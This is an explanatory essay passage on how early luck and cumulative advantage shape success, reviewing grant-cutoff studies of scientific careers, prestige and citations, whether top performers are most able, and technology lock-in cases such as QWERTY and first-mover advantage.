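*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 11 AI agents competed. Each agent repeatedly picked one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. When only one agent ran on the stronger of two models, it had a small and uncertain advantage. With two or three such agents the advantage was gone, and with six they did worse than the agents on the weaker model, apparently because they tended to make the same choice. This isn't a case of cumulative advantage, since agents won by making the less popular choice, but it shows that a better model can lose its advantage when rivals use it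 too.

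## Natural experiments on early success in science

To test whether early success in science leads to later success, researchers have looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decided who succeeded early. They can't reasonably assign early success at random, as they did with upvotes and donations.

Comparing early winners with early losers can't show whether early success itself helps, because the winners may go on winning due to greater skill. If grant panels choose well, scientists who win an early grant will do better later even if the grant has no effect. Adjusting for publications and citations removes only part of this problem, since panels also judge things those counts don't capture, such as the quality of the proposed research.

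### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Many funders rank applicants by review score and fund those above a cutoff. Regression discontinuity uses this rule to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of ability. Suppose that each step up the ranking raises an applicant's chance of winning a later grant by one percentage point, because higher-ranked applicants are slightly better. If the last applicant to miss out has a 15% chance and the first to get funded has a 26% chance, ability accounts for one point of the difference and the grant for the other ten. As the two applicants get closer in score, the part due to ability shrinks towards zero, so the estimate is

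effect = average outcome just above the cutoff − average outcome just below it

The method assumes that ability changes smoothly with score and that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. This is plausible for grants because reviewers often disagree, so a different panel could easily have reversed the order of two applicants with similar scores. A narrow win is therefore mostly luck, and comparing narrow winners with narrow losers comes close to showing how the same career would have gone with a different early result.

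Researchers can check that applicants on either side of the funding cutoff had similar records before the decision, and that later outcomes don't jump between neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list. Even if both checks pass, the result applies only to people near the cutoff. The grant might matter more or less to an outstanding applicant whom any panel would have funded.

### Dutch early-career grants

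Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this method to the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhDs in the Netherlands. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

| | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
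| Were full professors in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Narrow winners also won more money from the main Dutch and European grant programmes. Excluding the Veni itself, they were ahead by an average of €40,000 after four years and about €180,000 after eight, when they had more than twice as much as the narrow losers. They won later grants more often, but those grants were no larger. Applicants in neighbouring ranks on the same side of the cutoff did not differ significantly, which supports the view that the first grant caused the gap.

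The €180,000 is 40% of the roughly €450,000 difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants. Bol and colleagues conclude that the Matthew effect plays a dominant role in funding inequality. But the first grant can't explain the other 60%, which arose between applicants on the same side of the cutoff.

Some of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, although they had not left academia or moved abroad. By the figures in the table, 25% of the narrow losers who applied won the grant, compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. By this calculation, not applying explains about 30% of the gap. Using the winners' success rate instead raises the share to about half.

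The rest comes from winners succeeding more often when they applied. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the grant may have given winners more time to write a good proposal. The success rates may also understate the winners' advantage, since the losers who applied again were perhaps more capable or determined than those who didn't.

In *Up or out?*, Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel also used a cutoff to study Dutch research grants for individuals. They found that winning a grant made a successful career in science more likely. The two studies probably share many applicants, so they are not fully independent evidence.

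### The same comparison at six other funders

The effect looks much smaller in a larger set of programmes. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the UK. Most of these funders had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated one from past decisions and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it.

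| | Later won funding, without an early grant | Later won funding, with an early grant |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15% | 26% |
| Applicants near the cutoff | 18% | 20% |

Traag and colleagues estimate the difference near the cutoff at about three percentage points before rounding. So about three of the eleven points in the overall gap look causal, and the other eight reflect earlier differences between the applicants.

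The estimate near the cutoff is imprecise because it is based on only 1,699 applications. Traag and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.087 that the true difference is zero or negative. If the two groups were about the same size, a 95% interval would run from roughly −1 to +6 points. The effect could be zero or twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the 16-point effect in the Netherlands.

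The gap between winners and losers also varied widely by funder. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of narrow losers later won funding, perhaps partly because the funder there encourages its grant holders to apply again. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the figures were 38% for winners and 50% for losers. That funder gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who miss out, which may have helped them catch up. For most individual funders, though, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

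One public reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* called the evidence for the Matthew effect "very strong and convincing", which suits the second part of the analysis better than the comparison near the cutoff. In the second part, Traag and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the applications. In this model, each applicant has an unobserved quality that affects both citations and review scores. They then estimated how an earlier grant changes the behaviour and reviews of applicants of the same quality.

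An applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years if they had won an earlier grant, and a 29% chance if they had not. Earlier funding did not raise later review scores and may have lowered them slightly, though the direction depended on the model's assumptions. The advantage therefore seems to come from applying again more often, not from more favorable reviews. If both groups succeeded equally often when they applied, the difference in reapplication would raise the chance of a later grant by about a quarter, more than enough to produce the gap near the cutoff.

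Quality is estimated in the model only from citations and review scores. An ambitious scientist might impress a panel in other ways and also apply more often, in which case the estimated effect of the grant would include an effect of ambition. The data also don't follow people from one funder to another, so if rejected applicants tend to try elsewhere next time, the figures overstate how much they lose.

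*Science Utopia?* (2026) used AI agents to simulate scientists. Every applicant near the funding cutoff applied again, and narrow winners had no detectable advantage in funding over the next three simulated years. This is weak evidence for the reapplication explanation, because the estimate is imprecise and the agents had no other careers to turn to after a rejection.

### Whether early funding improves the work

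Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff, as one might expect if the first grant had made early winners better scientists and so more deserving of later grants. Higher-ranked applicants had better records than lower-ranked ones, but this relationship was the same before and after the competition. In the urn model's terms, the grant seems to have increased a scientist's stake without increasing fitness, at least as far as citation counts can measure it.

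Studies of other funders have mostly found similar results. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) compared applicants near the cutoff for European Research Council grants and found no significant effect of winning on the quantity or quality of their research.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 applicants who reached the final stage of early-career competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council. They weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched in age, past funding, citations and other recorded characteristics, rather than using a cutoff. Winners later received more research income but had no more publications or citations overall.

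Among women, however, winners had more citations than losers. More than half of the women interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award, and women praised the protected time the scheme gave them, so the money may have been more useful to them than to men. The effects on income are less certain than they look, because Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 losers who had won a similar award from another funder. These were presumably among the most successful losers, so excluding them makes the income gap between winners and losers look larger.

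### Whether rejection makes scientists better

One well-known result points in the opposite direction. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for an R01 grant, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. They compared 561 applicants who narrowly won a grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups had been similar beforehand on all 11 characteristics measured.

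A narrow loss increased the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But the losers who stayed published as many papers as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of these losers' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The losers received less NIH money at first, but the difference disappeared in the second five years.

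Wang, Jones and Wang considered two explanations. The losers might have learned something from failure or worked harder because of it, or failure might have driven out the weaker losers and left a better group. To test the second explanation, they removed winners with few hits and many papers until the same proportion of each group remained. The losers still did better, so Wang, Jones and Wang concluded that selection alone could not explain the result and that the setback seemed to have improved the people who persevered.

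Traag and colleagues found the same pattern, but they think selection produces it. Among people near the cutoff who applied again after five years, the papers that losers had published in the meantime averaged 6.35 times the normal citation rate for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for winners. There was no clear difference when they included people near the cutoff who hadn't reapplied. If rejection improved scientists, some of the improvement should have appeared in this wider group, unless those who didn't reapply got worse.

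They also showed with a simulation why removing the weakest winners may not solve the problem. In it, 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers have the same range of citation rates. Twenty winners apply again, regardless of their citations, while only the ten most cited losers do. The losers who reapply average about the 95th percentile, and the winners about the 50th. Removing the ten least cited of those 20 winners raises the winners' average to about the 74th percentile. The losers still look much better, although rejection has not changed anyone's work.

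This explanation of the NIH result is plausible but unproven, because the replication did not include the NIH and measured average citation rates instead of hit papers. Wang, Jones and Wang had also found no difference in earlier records between the winners and losers who stayed. Still, the setback effect appears fragile. Traag and colleagues found no sign of it at any of the six funders over ten years, and a reviewer noted that even the five-year effect seemed to come almost entirely from the Austrian Science Fund. Another reviewer suggested that early-career grants often require winners to start a new line of research, which could lower their citation rates for a while.

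### Prestige and papers already published

The grant studies mix the effects of money, confidence and reputation. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, isolated the effect of reputation by looking at papers scientists published before receiving a major honour. The honour and the money that came with it could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations had to come from a change in how other scientists saw or noticed them.

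Azoulay and colleagues studied the honour of being appointed an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. They matched 3,636 papers by future investigators with 3,636 papers by winners of other early-career prizes. The papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had nearly the same citation history up to the appointment.

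The overall effect was small. In the ten years after the appointment, the investigators' papers gained an average of about 40 citations and the matched papers about 36, a difference of 11%. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* gives a similar figure of 12% and quotes Azoulay as saying that the effect is not "overwhelming".

Nearly all of this gain was in papers from the year just before the appointment. Over ten years, they received about 24 more citations than the control papers, which averaged 68. This 35% increase would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Azoulay and colleagues found little or no effect for papers at least two years old.

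Reputation mattered most where quality was hard to judge. Among the recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals and was concentrated in papers on new topics and papers that drew on several fields. Scientists who were already highly cited gained almost nothing, while younger and less-cited ones gained more. This resembles the group experiments with factual questions, in which people seemed to rely more on the majority when they were less sure of their judgment.

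However, the match is also weakest for the recent papers. A paper published a year before the appointment had little citation history to compare, and it may have helped persuade the committee to choose its author. Some of the 35% could therefore reflect promise that the committee recognised but the matching didn't account for. Azoulay and colleagues found that the extra citations didn't come mainly from the scientific elite from which the institute chose its committees, but this doesn't rule out the committee having good judgment.

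Azoulay and colleagues' results also show how easily a comparison can overstate the effect of prestige. For papers written after the appointment, investigators had a citation advantage of about 12% when they were matched only on the scientists' records. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when both papers also had to be in the same journal. However, studying only old papers excludes whatever a prestigious scientist gains from better students, equipment and access to journals, so the full effect of the honour on a career could be larger than its effect on citations to those papers.

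### How large the effect of early luck is

Early luck affects scientific careers, but only moderately in most of these settings, and much of the gap between early winners and losers reflects differences that existed before the decision. The main exception is the Dutch result, which shows that a narrow decision can matter a great deal under some funding systems. The average across the six other funders is a better guide to the usual effect.

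The split into three causal points and eight others assumes that a grant has about the same effect on all applicants. The effect could be larger for weaker applicants, who might otherwise give up, or smaller for strong ones, who would find money elsewhere. Traag and colleagues' model suggests that the effect on reapplication extends beyond the cutoff, but their data can't determine its size for each kind of applicant.

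It is also unclear how often one early win leads to an advantage that keeps growing. The Dutch funding gap widened between the fourth and eighth years, though this may be partly because recent PhDs need several years before they can compete for the larger grants. The NIH funding gap closed within ten years, and the extra citations that came with the Howard Hughes appointment peaked in the first year and then declined.

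Differences between scientists before a funding decision may reflect luck rather than talent. By the time scientists apply for their first grant, they have spent years in good or bad laboratories, with supervisors who may or may not have helped them publish. A cutoff study compares them after this training, so any luck in it counts as part of their quality.

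## How much of a track record is skill

The grant studies estimated how much an early win adds to later success. Employers and investors usually face the reverse problem of estimating ability from success. Whoever has done best is often the most able, but when success makes further success more likely, the best record can indicate less ability than a slightly worse one.

### Why the top performers may not be the most able

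Denrell and Liu explained how this can happen in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). An evaluator often doesn't know how much feedback contributed to a success. Fairly good results are hard to get without ability, but strong feedback can give a mediocre competitor an extreme result. An extreme result therefore suggests that feedback was strong and luck mattered more than usual.

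Suppose half of all products are good and half are poor, and each product meets ten customers. In half of the markets, customers decide independently, and a good product wins each customer with probability 60%, a poor one with probability 40%. In the other half, everyone copies the first customer, so a product gets all ten or none. An investor who sees only the number of customers should draw these conclusions:

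| Customers won out of ten | Probability that the product is good |
|---|---|
| 6 | 69% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 60% |

A product that wins nine of ten customers must come from a market without copying, where a good product is about 26 times as likely as a poor one to get that result. A product that wins all ten almost certainly comes from a market with copying, so its record reflects only one customer's choice.

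Even rare copying has this effect. If it occurs in only one market in a hundred, it produces about 62% of the perfect results, and a product with ten out of ten customers has a 74% probability of being good. But if the investor knew that the customers had decided independently, ten out of ten would be the best possible sign, and that probability would be 98%.

Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe evidence from 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. After a top-20 hit, an act's next single reached no higher than 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best prospects for their next single. This is surprising because a top-20 hit should bring more attention to an act's next single. But a chart position measures popularity, so the result is better evidence about who will repeat a success than about who has talent.

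### Are the highest earners the most able?

The evidence from earnings is mixed. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Cognitive ability rose strongly with wages overall, but levelled off at one standard deviation above average for wages above about €60,000 a year. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

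*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found no plateau in very similar data from Finland. The relationship between ability and earnings became steeper towards the top. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th earnings percentile. Terviö's note is a preliminary draft, and he could not explain the difference from Sweden. One possible reason is that his measure of earnings includes income from running a business. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence for a general rule.

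A plateau in cognitive ability also wouldn't show that top earners are overpaid, because the best-paid jobs may depend more on other abilities. According to Fortune (2023), the Swedish researchers found no evidence that men with extraordinary wages were "more deserving than those who earn only half those wages", but they measured the men's cognitive ability when they were young conscripts.

Very high performance can also be a sign of risk-taking. Liu and Tsay review a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which the winner among very many competitors is likely to be the one with the most variable results. For example, if 100 cautious firms average 110 points with a standard deviation of 10, and 100 bold firms average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the best cautious firm typically scores about 135 and the best bold firm about 175. The winner is almost always a bold firm,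 even though the bold firms are worse on average.

### When everyone knows that feedback is strong

In their 2012 argument, Denrell and Liu assume that evaluators are unsure how strong the feedback is. In a market with well-known network effects, evaluators learn nothing new about feedback from a very large market share, so it doesn't count against the leader. Denrell and Liu show in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that the misleading results in such markets are in the middle of the range.

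In a hypothetical set of markets, each has one good product and one poor one. The good product ends with 80% of the market if it gets an early break and 35% if its rival does, which leaves the poor product with 20% or 65%. A product with 65% is therefore worse than one with 35%. We can tell because it had the early break and still didn't reach 80%. At the top, however, higher share again means higher quality, since a product with 80% is better than one with 65%.

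Denrell and Liu found this pattern in action and adventure films. Average audience ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again for the biggest sellers. They found no dip among dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas and so have weaker feedback. This comparison supports their explanation, although ratings depend on who chose to see each film.

The order of successes and failures can also matter. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, analyse competitors who try twice, where the first result changes the chances of success in the second. In one example, good competitors succeed on the first try 60% of the time and poor ones 40%. After an early success, their chances on the second try are 70% and 59.5%, because the resources gained from success nearly make up for low quality. After an early failure, the chances fall to 50% and 5%.

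Out of 1,000 good and 1,000 poor competitors, 420 good and 238 poor ones succeed twice, while 200 good and 30 poor ones succeed after failing. A competitor who succeeds after failing therefore has an 87% chance of being good, compared with 64% for one who succeeds twice.

This depends on early failure hurting poor competitors much more than good ones. If poor competitors still succeeded 30% of the time after a failure, the figure would drop from 87% to 53%, and a perfect record would again be the better sign.

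Among songs in the Music Lab data that reached the same final market share, those that started badly were of higher quality than those that started well. Denrell and colleagues report a similar pattern among Canadian ice hockey players who reached the National Hockey League. Players the country's junior league had not initially selected scored more points and earned more than those it had selected. The song data are cleaner evidence, because the players may have responded to rejection by trying harder.

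### A stable personal factor

A career consists of many works, so it should be possible to separate what is constant about a person from the luck of each work. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this for scientists in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. In their Q-model, the number of citations a paper receives is

c = Q × p

where *Q* is a factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so averaging over many papers cancels most of the luck and leaves an estimate of *Q*.

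The model is based on the random-impact rule, Sinatra and colleagues' name for the finding that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they publish. If a scientist publishes 50 papers, the first and the last each have a 2% chance of being the most cited. Scientists often publish their most cited paper fairly early, mainly because they publish more papers then.

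Sinatra and colleagues fitted the model to about 2,900 physicists and reproduced the distribution of their citations. The variance was about 0.93 for log *p* (luck) and about 0.21 for log *Q* (the personal factor), so the personal factor accounted for about 18% of the variation between papers and luck for the rest.

These figures also show why a single hit is a poor guide to *Q*. If two physicists have the same *Q* but one publishes 100 papers and the other 10, the first can expect their best paper to get about 2.5 times as many citations. To match that with 10 papers, the second would need a *Q* about two standard deviations higher.

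In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) note that other researchers have found the same pattern in film, music and books. They also describe the main objection. In the 2020 preprint *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Mikhail Simkin argues that *Q* reflects promotion more than the quality of the work.

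The model can't resolve this objection, because *Q* includes anything that multiplies the impact of all of a person's works. If a famous university doubles the citations of every paper its staff write, it doubles their *Q* without making the papers any better. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledged that their model would be unchanged if *Q* came from education or institution. So *Q* helps predict how a person's next work will do, but it isn't a measure of talent.

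The random timing of hits is better evidence about feedback. If each success greatly increased the impact of later works, the biggest hits would tend to come late in a career. They don't, which suggests that fame carries over only weakly from paper to paper, unless something else, such as declining ability, offsets its effect.

### Software careers and generative AI

Ibrahim and Zaki applied these tests to open-source software, where employers often use public records of code to judge applicants. They used records of code submitted to GitHub from January 2015 to September 2025, and counted one person's contribution to one project as a "work". They measured a work's impact by the number of other software packages that came to depend on it, usually within five years, compared with works from the same year and programming community. Almost two thirds of works had no impact by this measure.

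They registered their analysis plan in advance, explored half of the data, and used the other half to confirm the results. The main analysis covered about 14,000 careers in each half.

The biggest hits again came at almost random points in a career. On a scale where 1 is the last work in a career, the average position of the biggest hit was 0.548, compared with 0.562 expected by chance. To match chance exactly, the biggest hit would have to move to a different tenth of the scale in only about 2% of careers. The slight lean towards early works was stronger in longer careers, perhaps because early projects had more time to attract attention and faced less competition.

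To estimate the personal factor, Ibrahim and Zaki measured the correlation between the impacts of works that were *k* places apart in a person's career, and fitted the curve

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

*A* is the part of the correlation that never fades, which they attribute to a stable difference between people. The second term is momentum, a temporary boost from recent success that fades as works get further apart because ρ is below 1. *A* was about 0.25 in both halves of the data, so the stable factor accounted for about a quarter of the variation in impact, and momentum and the luck of each project accounted for the rest.

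Ibrahim and Zaki also report that the stable factor explains only about 19% of why success persists from one work to the next, and momentum the other 81%. This split is much less reliable. They had no data on package dependencies for part of 2020 to 2022, so they interpolated it. Without the affected measurements, the stable factor's share rose to 35% in one half of the data and 100% in the other.

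The fitted curve gives another reason for doubt. In the main analysis, momentum fades within a single work, so the stable factor explains nearly all the correlation even between neighbouring works. The 81% comes from extending the curve to a distance of zero, where it implies a correlation of about 1.3, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1.

Ibrahim and Zaki call the stable quarter "positional advantage" because it includes visibility and reputation as well as ability. It could also include luck, if an early hit permanently raised a programmer's profile.

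They then compared the same people before 2020 and after January 2023, when generative AI tools had begun to spread. The stable factor should have become less important if AI mainly helped weaker programmers, or more important if it mainly helped those already ahead. Among 421 people in the confirmation half, the factor's share rose from 0.29 to 0.38, but it also rose by 0.06 in an earlier group that had simply grown older. After allowing for this, the estimated change was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.23.

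This interval is so wide that AI could have changed the share substantially in either direction. The comparison also covers only the beginning of the AI period. The works Ibrahim and Zaki counted began by about September 2023, because their records end in September 2025 and they excluded works with less than two years of data. We can learn little from the result about programming with the much more capable AI agents that came later.

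### The "talent versus luck" simulation

In *Talent versus Luck* (2018), Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda used a simulation to argue that the most successful people are mostly lucky. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people a talent score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone started with 10 units of capital and lived through 40 years of random events, half of them lucky and half unlucky. An unlucky event halved a person's capital, and a lucky event doubled it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent.

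In one run, the richest person ended with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit.

This result follows largely from the rules. If everyone meets ten events, one extra standard deviation of talent adds half a doubling of wealth on average, while luck has a standard deviation of about 2.8 doublings. Talent therefore explains about 3% of the variation in the logarithm of wealth. Either doubling the spread of talent or giving everyone 40 events raises this share to about 12%.

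Talent also gives no protection from bad luck in the simulation. If talent helped people avoid losses as much as it helps them exploit opportunities, its share with ten events would rise from 3% to 17%. So the simulation shows that luck can dominate under certain assumptions, but those assumptions need separate evidence.

A narrow spread of talent may be realistic in some professions. Liu and Tsay describe an argument from March's work in the 1970s that repeated selection removes the less able and leaves skilled survivors who differ little from each other. Data on the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents largely fitted this. The argument applies better to finalists for a senior job than to the whole population.

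The single run also makes the winner look more ordinary than the model usually does. After ten events, someone eight doublings ahead, like the richest person in that run, has an expected talent of about 0.70, which is higher than that of about five in six of the 1,000 people.

### How long a firm's success has to last

Books about great companies often treat a long run of high profits as proof of good management. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed tested this in *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?* (2012), using US companies from 1965 to 2008. They compared actual records with those that would occur if all firms had the same chances of moving between performance ranks from year to year. The comparison is demanding because it allows firms that did well last year a better chance of doing well again.

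If every firm had an independent 20% chance of landing in the top fifth each year, a given firm's chance of being there for ten years in a row would be about one in ten million. If firms in the top fifth instead had a 70% chance of staying there the next year, about eight out of 1,000 identical firms would be there throughout a given ten-year period. The chance of seeing even one such firm would fall below one in twenty only for runs of at least 25 years.

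Henderson and colleagues found many more firms with sustained high performance than chance predicted. This is good evidence of lasting differences between firms, but those differences may not be in skill. The chance benchmark accounts only for the advantage of last year's rank, so the extra firms could have stayed at the top because of a patent or an early lead that strong feedback had made permanent.

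Survival has a similar weakness as evidence of skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that if luck has lasting effects, the average skill of those who survive repeated selection can rise at first and later fall.

Ignoring track records would still be a mistake. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) analyse how an organisation can best choose the more able of two people from rough measures of their performance. Even when noise is much larger than the difference in ability, the best selection process favours whoever did well early. An organisation that chooses sensibly will therefore turn some early luck into a lasting advantage.

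Leaders are usually more able than the average competitor, but a long record can come from very few independent successes. Several widely used projects, built with different teams, are better evidence of a programmer's ability than a single hit that has stayed popular for ten years.

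## What the history of technology markets shows

Technology markets are a good place to look for early leads that strong feedback has made permanent, because many products benefit from network effects, improve as engineers learn from their use, and become cheaper to make in larger numbers. Competing technologies also differ in measurable capability, unlike the songs in Music Lab.

### Arthur's two technologies

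The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how such a market can settle on the worse product. His model is best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), but he had set it out earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Buyers arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half are of type R, who prefer A when the two are equally common, and half are of type S, who prefer B. The value of each technology to each type of buyer is:

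| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyers | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S buyers | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers who chose A and B, and *r* and *s* are the value of one more adopter to each type of buyer.

While the numbers are close, R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B, so the leader depends on the order in which they happen to arrive. But S buyers also switch to A once

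n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

After that, everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Similarly, R buyers switch to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Until either group switches, A's lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, and it eventually reaches one of the two limits.

Suppose an extra adopter is worth the same to everyone, but R buyers prefer A twice as strongly as S buyers prefer B. S buyers might switch to A when it is 10 adopters ahead, while R buyers would switch to B only when it is 20 ahead. A is the better technology for buyers as a whole, but it wins with probability 20/(10 + 20), or two thirds, and B takes the entire market the other third of the time. It takes an average of 200 buyers to settle the contest. If the network effect were ten times weaker, it would take about 100 times as many buyers, but the odds would be the same.

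The strength of the network effect does change the odds if A is better in the sense that more people prefer it. Suppose 52.4% of buyers prefer A, which corresponds to the 10% edge in the urn model, and both types switch at the same lead. The formula for unequal groups in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* then gives:

| Lead at which the other type switches | A wins |
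|---|---|
| 10 adopters | 72% |
| 20 adopters | 87% |
| 50 adopters | 99% |

When network effects are weaker, a technology needs a larger lead to lock in the market, so the majority's preference has more time to outweigh the luck of who adopted first.

Arthur's model leaves out several things that could keep the better technology in the market. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut the price of the better one, and buyers never choose again. The benefit of extra adopters also grows without limit in the model. Arthur notes that if this benefit levels off, the two technologies can share the market.

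Arthur suggested that petrol engines may have beaten steam in early cars through a small lead gained between 1896 and 1898. He cited a 1970 NASA study as evidence that steam could have been as good. The study concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur was cautious about these engineering claims, and an estimate made 70 years after the contest can't show how steam cars would have developed.

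### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine to keep the type bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. QWERTY's position was still weak at the start of the 1880s, when only about 5,000 machines in the United States used it. Rival designs avoided jams in other ways, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

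David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Because typists could not easily switch layouts and manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, the main makers of rival machines added QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905.

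This explains why one layout won, but David also called it the "wrong system". His evidence was the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He wrote that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it gained enough speed to cover the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to a critique of the Navy study archived on Yarchive, the researchers compared the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but the QWERTY group's average speeds over the first four and last four days. Averaging would make steady progress in the QWERTY group look smaller. Dvorak himself also seems to have helped oversee the study, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

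In the 1950s, the US General Services Administration commissioned Earle Strong to run a better-controlled test. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists needed 100 hours of practice on Dvorak to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside a matched group on QWERTY and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, so his test hasn't settled the matter either.

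If Dvorak were 5% faster, a trained typist would need about 2,000 hours of typing, roughly a year of full-time work, to recover the 100 hours spent retraining. Staying with QWERTY could therefore be sensible for most trained typists even if Dvorak were slightly better. The evidence supports David's account of how a small early lead became a standard, but it does not show that a clearly better keyboard lost.

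Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger of getting stuck with one was mostly "in the minds of theorists". That conclusion goes too far, because later experiments produced lasting majorities for inferior options when the quality gap was small or people saw only what others had chosen.

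David himself wrote that the QWERTY story doesn't establish how much of the world works this way. To find out, researchers need to study a set of markets they did not choose for their surprising outcomes.

### How often pioneers survive

Business researchers long believed that the first company in a market usually keeps a large share. In PIMS, a widely used survey database, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half led their markets. But the database included only businesses that still existed, and these businesses classified themselves, so 52% of them counted as pioneers.

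Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked for the companies that had disappeared. They searched old periodicals and books for the first company to sell each kind of product. Where possible, they relied on articles written at the time, because successful firms often acquire a reputation for having been first. Chux disposable nappies went on sale in 1950, 11 years before Pampers. Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer, preceded Miller Lite by 14 years, although an earlier study had treated Miller Lite as the pioneer.

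Golder and Tellis traced 36 product categories in detail. They also identified each category's early leader, the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly:

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Survivor bias explains much of the difference from the older figures. Failed pioneers have a market share of zero, and leaving them out raises pioneers' average share from 10% to 19%. The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, so a brand picked at random would lead its market about 10% of the time. By that rough standard, being first brought almost no advantage.

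The result depends partly on how broadly one defines a market. Xerox entered the copier market after 3M, but it pioneered plain-paper copiers. Nearly every leader counts as a pioneer if the categories are narrow enough, so Golder and Tellis used broad ones. Their sample was not random, but the bias probably favoured pioneers, since seven of the categories were chosen because they had famous ones. They measured market share rather than profit, so some of the failed pioneers may have made good profits before they failed.

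The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis attribute the leaders' success to recognising an opportunity and committing large resources to it. In the urn model, a pioneer with a few customers when the market starts to grow has only a small advantage, and a well-funded newcomer can quickly build a larger one. Early leaders had also beaten their rivals once already, which could reflect either ability or luck.

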